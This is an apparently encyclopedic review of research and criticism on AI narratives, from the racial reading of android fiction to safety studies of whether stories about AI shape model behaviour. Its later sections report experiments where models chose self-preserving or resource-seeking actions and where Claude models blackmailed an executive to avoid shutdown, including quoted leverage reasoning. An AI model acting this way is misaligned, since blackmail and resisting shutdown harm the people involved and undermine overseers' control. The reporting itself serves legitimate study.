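They discussed three possible solutions. Designers could avoid human features, as Sparrow recommends, but human features often help people to trust a machine. In one study, people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race, and the effect was particularly strong for Black participants. Writers could criticise the stereotype openly, as in Maeve's story, or actors of colour could play powerful and intelligent machines, as Mackie does.

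### Two critics whom the reply did not answer

The 2021 reply deals only with Park. In 2022 a scholar of literature and film objected that Cave and Dihal had overlooked the range of identities in their own examples, above all in *Ex Machina*. The scholar accepted their general finding but counted seven androids in the film: three White, three clearly not White, and Ava, who covers her mechanical frame with skin and parts from an Asian model before she leaves. A Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, plays the genius who invents them, and the White programmer ends the film locked in the laboratory.

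The commentator cited only the 2020 paper, although Cave and Dihal had already published their reply to Park. Their reading of Kyoko and Jasmine still answers part of the objection, since counting non-White faces reveals little about what those characters are allowed to do. But they wrote as if the film had three androids, which makes its racial hierarchy look simpler than it is. Three of the earlier models are White, and another, played by the Mongolian actress Gana Bayarsaikhan, demands her freedom and smashes her arms against the glass of her cell.

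A much more hostile response had appeared some months before the reply, and Cave and Dihal did not mention it. *The White of the AI* (Quillette, 2021), by a co-author of a book on AI and robotics, rejected the racial reading altogether. The essayist counted only 39 images in the paper, 35 of them from the two Google searches. In the results for "artificial intelligence", the essayist found just two pictures of recognisably white bodies and thought the blue backgrounds more striking than anything to do with race. The results for robots showed some machines several times from different angles, and the essayist thought a white plastic robot hardly more suggestive of race than a white bathtub or fridge.

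The complaint about the sample and the point about plastic are both fair. Two searches on one day, with no stated rule for classifying the pictures, are weak evidence for a general claim, even in a paper that describes its methods as qualitative.

Other parts of the essay are weaker. The essayist accused Cave and Dihal of leaving out the androids of *Westworld*, although they had named the series as an exception. The essayist also argued that AI cannot be excluding people of colour, because so many people in India and China work in it and Singh was the most common surname at a leading conference. Cave and Dihal had limited their argument to the English-speaking West, and surnames at one conference are weak evidence about hiring there. Still, employment figures are the right kind of evidence for a claim about who enters the field, and neither side produced them.

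### Fiction as metaphor

Other critics have objected to the study of AI narratives more generally. Isabella Hermann, a researcher in Berlin who writes about science fiction, cited the 2019 article on hopes and fears and "The Whiteness of AI" in a short letter, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (Hermann, 2020). She developed the objection in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021), where she quoted Cave and Dihal's 2019 demand that stories about intelligent machines should "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". She thought this was a sensible rule for science communication but a bad one for science fiction.

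Hermann argued that a film needs drama, and drama needs characters with whom an audience can identify. Ava looks human because the plot requires Caleb to fall for her, and the film is not meant as a guide for engineers. Machines in fiction also stand for other things. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, represents anyone who wants to be accepted as an equal. HAL can stand for an organisation that blames "human error" because it cannot admit its own faults. Requiring writers to be accurate about technology, she argued, would weaken these meanings and give writers a responsibility that belongs to politicians, scientists and science communicators.

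In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) also blames literal readings of fiction. She suggests that Stanley Kubrick, in making *2001*, fell for a story that AI scientists were telling. If so, AI research and film influenced each other.

Hermann argues that if stories influence research, public opinion and regulation, then taking them literally is dangerous, because it draws attention away from how governments and companies already use AI for surveillance and discrimination. In that respect she is close to Cave and Dihal. Her most awkward example for them is *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary that their Centre helped to make, in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into releasing it. Hermann thought this reinforced the clichés that science communicators ought to correct.

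On race, she disagreed with them about what the casting of androids reveals. She took it as evidence of how the film industry treats actors of colour, and the more varied casts of *Westworld* and *Humans* as evidence that the industry is changing. She thought neither revealed much about technology.

The best reply comes from Dihal's chapter in the 2020 collection *AI Narratives*, where she argued that stories of AI uprisings repeat much older accounts of people used as tools and are not really about the technology. Cave and Dihal also acknowledged in 2021 that portrayals of AI often explore themes such as motherhood or mortality. They therefore don't treat fiction as a forecast, and a story meant as a metaphor can still mislead someone who takes it literally. But this defends only their interest in the effects of fiction. The demand for accuracy in the 2019 article is hard to reconcile with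 Dihal's chapter, and Hermann has the stronger argument on that point.

Hermann's distinction between real risks and dramatic devices has also become harder to defend. She wrote in 2021 that the risks of AI did not lie in autonomous machines. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a story about a machine pursuing a goal in a way its makers did not intend is no longer only a metaphor.

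### Too many human-like machines

In a review of *AI Narratives*, Henrickson (2020) praised the historical research but found the conclusions less imaginative than she had expected of a book about imaginative thinking. She wrote that the contributors nearly always measured machines against people and presented the machines as superhuman, as slaves or as both. She wanted more attention to forms of intelligence unlike our own. One chapter began to do this by using Victorian fiction to ask whether machines might be creative in their own way.

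Cave and Dihal share some of this dissatisfaction, and had already criticised humanoid bodies in the 2018 report. They went further in their reply to Park, who had argued that robot servants do not end the exploitation of people of colour, because many of the workers who make the machines are poor and out of sight. Cave and Dihal called for "wholly different ways of framing AI", as something that people make from resources, labour and data. Their model was the 2008 film *Sleep Dealer*, in which Mexican workers remotely operate robots in the United States from their home towns. Gabriel Recchia expressed a similar wish at the end of the last chapter of *AI Narratives*. Recchia observed that screen stories favour rebellious robots over the ways real systems fail, such as a robot that throws a pancake as high as possible because its instructions reward keeping the pancake in the air.

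Their research nevertheless concentrates on the machines they would like to see less of. "The Whiteness of AI" is an example. By Quillette's count, more than a dozen of the seventeen pictures for "artificial intelligence" included circuitry and eight showed brains. Cave and Dihal set such pictures aside as too abstract to have a race, and searched again for robots. That was reasonable for a study of race, but it means that the paper says little about the most common pictures in its own first search. (Dihal's later work on stories from other parts of the world widened the range of cultures more than the range of machines.)

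### Companies as storytellers

Henrickson also wanted the collection to cover more non-fiction. Several critics have since focused on what companies and their supporters say about AI, without presenting their work as a response to Cave.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) examined claims that became common after the release of ChatGPT. He cited the 2020 collection only to explain that he was leaving fiction out. He argued that when companies promise to "democratise" AI, they usually mean that more businesses will be able to use it, while control stays with the few firms that can afford to build large models. He also argued that predicting AI will take people's jobs obscures the role of the managers who decide to cut them. Rehak thought such stories spread through misunderstanding or because they serve a commercial purpose.

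Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traced the marketing back to the 1955 grant proposal in which John McCarthy and others introduced the term "artificial intelligence". She argued that the name bundles unrelated technologies, and that scientists who talk about thinking machines "leverage their audiences' familiarity" with science fiction. The journalist Philip Ball made a similar argument about the fear of human extinction in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), writing that the industry had set the terms of debate by exploiting a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

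It is hard to describe everyone Ball names as a source of the warning as speaking for the industry, since they include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the heads of a research institute, and employees who left AI companies to criticise them. The critical scholars are also not always reliable guides to the technology. Rehak called "general purpose" a misleading marketing term, and Bender maintained that the systems sold as AI are all purpose-built. Both descriptions look dated now that a single model can do many kinds of skilled work, which shows how quickly corrections to stories about AI can go out of date.

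Cave has a good reply to the objection about scope. The 2018 report's definition of AI narratives already covered news and advertising, and his own chapter in *AI Narratives* deals with speculative non-fiction about "mind uploading", the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. According to Henrickson, he argued that storytelling devices had helped its advocates win public support, and that novels on the subject were "more nuanced and multisided". Critics of corporate storytelling hold a similar view. Bender and Ball's account also makes fiction more important to Cave's argument, because they say companies persuade people partly by drawing on stories the public already knows. The objection is stronger against the balance of the research, since most of Cave and Dihal's detailed examples come from fiction and they have published much less about who pays for a story and what the payer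 gets in return.

Another doubt is whether the 2018 report's recommendation, that a wider range of people tell stories about AI, would help. In *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that Bender co-hosted, the writer Reo Eveleth called it naive to think that technology executives would behave differently if they read better science fiction. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel already admire books that Eveleth thinks should make them uncomfortable. Eveleth suspected that stories in which clever, bullied boys turn out to deserve power had influenced such men more. Many of those stories contain no intelligent machines, so a study of AI narratives would miss them.

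## AI safety researchers and the effects of stories, 2020–2026

Some of the researchers most worried about AI share Cave's view that sensational fiction does harm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked why computer scientists had written so little about the technical side of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They suggested four reasons, including that the idea had first become popular as a science-fiction trope. They wrote that media reports still relied on sensational fiction and that this deterred some academics.

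Critch and Krueger suggested that prominent stories had kept researchers out of a field, though they offered this only as a possible explanation and did not survey anyone. Cave also claimed that stories affect which research goes ahead, but the 2018 Royal Society report predicted the opposite effect, that prominent stories would draw money towards a field. Both could be true, since a funder may like an exciting topic that an academic finds embarrassing.

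Critch and Krueger recommended moving past the fiction about AI, and cited Cave on a different matter. In a 2019 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued against splitting the debate about AI into near-term and long-term camps, because the two sets of problems are connected. Critch and Krueger used the paper to support their observation that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics.

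### Reasoning from fiction

The AI safety community had its own warning about fiction a decade before the AI Narratives project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in October 2007. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

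Yudkowsky's main objection was that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance, while a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one very specific future without the evidence to pick it over the others. He thought that viewers remember such films without believing them, and then reason as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

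This account of how fiction could mislead people is more precise than the 2018 report's, and it explains how a film could influence someone who sincerely denies believing it. But Yudkowsky's evidence for it came mostly from his own conversations.

The argument also implies that studying the history of AI stories cannot show which fears of AI are false. Yudkowsky once caught himself defending a view about brain-computer interfaces by explaining why a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was so weak. He decided that he had to argue the issue on its merits, whatever Vinge had written. By the same reasoning, a danger does not become less likely because a film depicted it first.

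### The distraction argument

The 2018 report said that debate about implausible humanoid robots could crowd out problems that AI already causes. After the release of ChatGPT, critics made a broader version of this argument against discussion of existential risk. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in Huw Price's reply *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some of the academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already expressed a similar worry. Cave's 2019 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh does not fit easily with the broader argument, because it treats near-term and long-term concerns as connected.

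Safety researchers usually reply that nobody has to choose between work on safe machines and the problems that sceptics would put first. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that the safety work may also help with those problems. However, it classifies sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that they are wrong.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took more care to state the argument before answering it. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

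- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation;
- companies frame public debate around future risks;
- politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

A further premise states that these effects, if real, distract from present harms.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy had influence over policy long before this debate. They pointed out that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cited evidence that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while discussion of extinction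 increased.

They concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but conceded that some distraction could occur. For instance, a developer worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction might think this ineffective.

That seems a fair verdict on the evidence critics had offered, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Attention to present harms could have grown, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though the paper's reasoning is open enough for readers to check.

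#### The survey experiments

Cave and Dihal's "Scary Robots" survey could not separate the effect of a story from other influences on respondents. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the kind of experiment that can isolate this effect. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second drew equally from the United States and the United Kingdom.

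Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts about existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

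The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose slightly in the first study, and there was at most weak evidence of the same effect in the third. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

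One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third study, which had 4,800 participants.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about distraction in politics. A respondent can rate every risk highly, but parliaments and funders have to choose because their time and money are limited. Asking people to rank the risks would have come closer to that choice. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two studies, but the main article reports only the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very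 different from following months of news coverage. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The study cites nothing by Cave, so it is not a reply to him. It still supports the first step of his argument, that stories about AI can change what people think of it, but it offers little evidence for one of the harms he expected to follow.

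The extinction story may not hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They found that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### Stories as training data

All the effects discussed so far depend on people hearing a story and then voting, investing or choosing a career differently. More recently, AI safety researchers have studied how stories could affect AI systems directly.

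In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict a very large body of text, including novels, film summaries, news and research papers about AI. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for example by training it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI behaving badly.

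None of the four routes in the 2018 report works this way. A story can have this effect without anyone believing it, and a film that no regulator has watched could matter if its plot summary is in the training data. The remedy also differs. Cave and his co-authors wanted a wider range of people to tell stories to the public, while a developer can change a model's training data without changing the stories the public hears.

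Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a post under the name TurnTrout (2025). He wanted developers to test the hypothesis and, if it held up, change how they train models. He did not want people who are pessimistic about AI to stop saying so, and he doubted that their silence would make much difference among trillions of words of training text.

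Turner was also cautious about the evidence, telling Transformer for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the bad behaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people had earlier predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they are looking for, or the predictions may have helped to produce the behaviour. There is at least one fairly clear, small-scale case of the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research.

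#### Tice and colleagues' experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including negative portrayals of characters such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

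Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, told it that it was an AI, and asked it to choose between two actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. The researchers left the situations in a second set out of the documents to check whether the models had learned something more general.

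| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the new situations. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. The experiment therefore supports the claim that descriptions of good behaviour produce better models much more strongly than the claim that descriptions of bad behaviour produce worse ones. The best evidence that existing stories do harm is that the model trained on very little text about AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

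The effects of pretraining weakened after post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained on extra text about AI behaving badly ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

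Tice and colleagues' documents included science fiction and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. This range fits Cave's broad definition of AI narratives, but it means the main experiment cannot show whether fiction matters more than, for example, technical papers about deceptive AI. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they were tested on questions with two options, which is very different from acting over many hours. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and could not afford to repeat the pretraining to see how much the results vary by chance.

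#### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic's work concerns much more capable models. In its best-known test, Claude worked with company emails in a fictional scenario and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few alternatives, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

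In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of preventing this misbehaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a human with an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of these methods and used about a twenty-eighth as much text.

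Kutasov and colleagues also had a model write stories about AI characters who act in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution together with such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes the stories work. They designed many of them to show good "mental health", but thought that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

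On whether fiction caused the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training had failed to correct it. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and didn't prepare it to act on its own with access to tools such as email. In another test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that it fell back on more general expectations about how an AI acts.

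They have much less evidence about where those expectations came from. They wrote that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction, but they did not train a model without science fiction to test this. The success of the new stories doesn't show that science fiction was the source, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The model could also have learned them from the many human beings in its pretraining text who lie and threaten to save themselves.

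Anthropic was less careful in public. It said on X that it believed Claude had picked up the behaviour from online writing in which AI is "evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) presented this as a statement about fictional stories. Elon Musk asked whether Yudkowsky was therefore to blame and added "Maybe me too", according to Fortune (2026). The Royal Society's press office had dropped a similar qualification in 2018 when it publicised Cave's report.

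The blackmail test has become a story that influences people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said, in an interview with Gideon Lewis-Kraus, that the test was meant to produce results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Such stories can become misleading as people retell them. Amanda Gefter gave an earlier example in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told television audiences that GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle for it. Gefter compared his account with transcripts of the test and called it "wildly misleading". The influence of such stories on people is much closer to what Cave studies than the training experiments are.

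Neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues mention Cave in their main text. Tice and colleagues credit essays by Turner and other writers on AI safety as their inspiration. Neither Cave nor Dihal appears to have commented publicly on either study.

### Imitation or goals

Many safety researchers have a different explanation for why an AI might resist being shut down. An AI that no longer exists cannot achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself. It has similar reasons to acquire resources and to stop people changing its goals. Swoboda and colleagues call this the instrumental convergence thesis and attribute it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, writers imagined machines like HAL because they had noticed a real problem, and removing HAL from the training data would not remove the problem.

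A blogger made this case against Anthropic in *Rousseau with GPUs*, comparing the company's explanation to saying that a prisoner distrusts his guards because he once saw a film about prisons. A science fiction writer made a similar point in a comment on the Transformer article, adding that an AI cannot know how to be good without knowing how to be bad.

The model's own explanations do not settle whether instrumental convergence or imitation of fiction accounts for its behavior. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would prevent this, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this reasoning, but a model imitating a fictional AI would also produce it, since AI characters in stories reason in the same way.

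The experiments count against the prisoner comparison as an account of current models. Tice and colleagues put all their models in the same situations, and the models made very different choices depending on their training text. If the situation alone produced the behaviour, changing the text should have made little difference. But these were small models answering short questions, and the instrumental convergence thesis is mainly about systems that can plan well enough to work out for themselves that survival is useful. Both explanations could be correct, with imitation mattering more in weaker models and goals in stronger ones. To separate them, researchers would need to give a goal to a highly capable model trained on almost no text about AI misbehaving, then threaten to shut it down.
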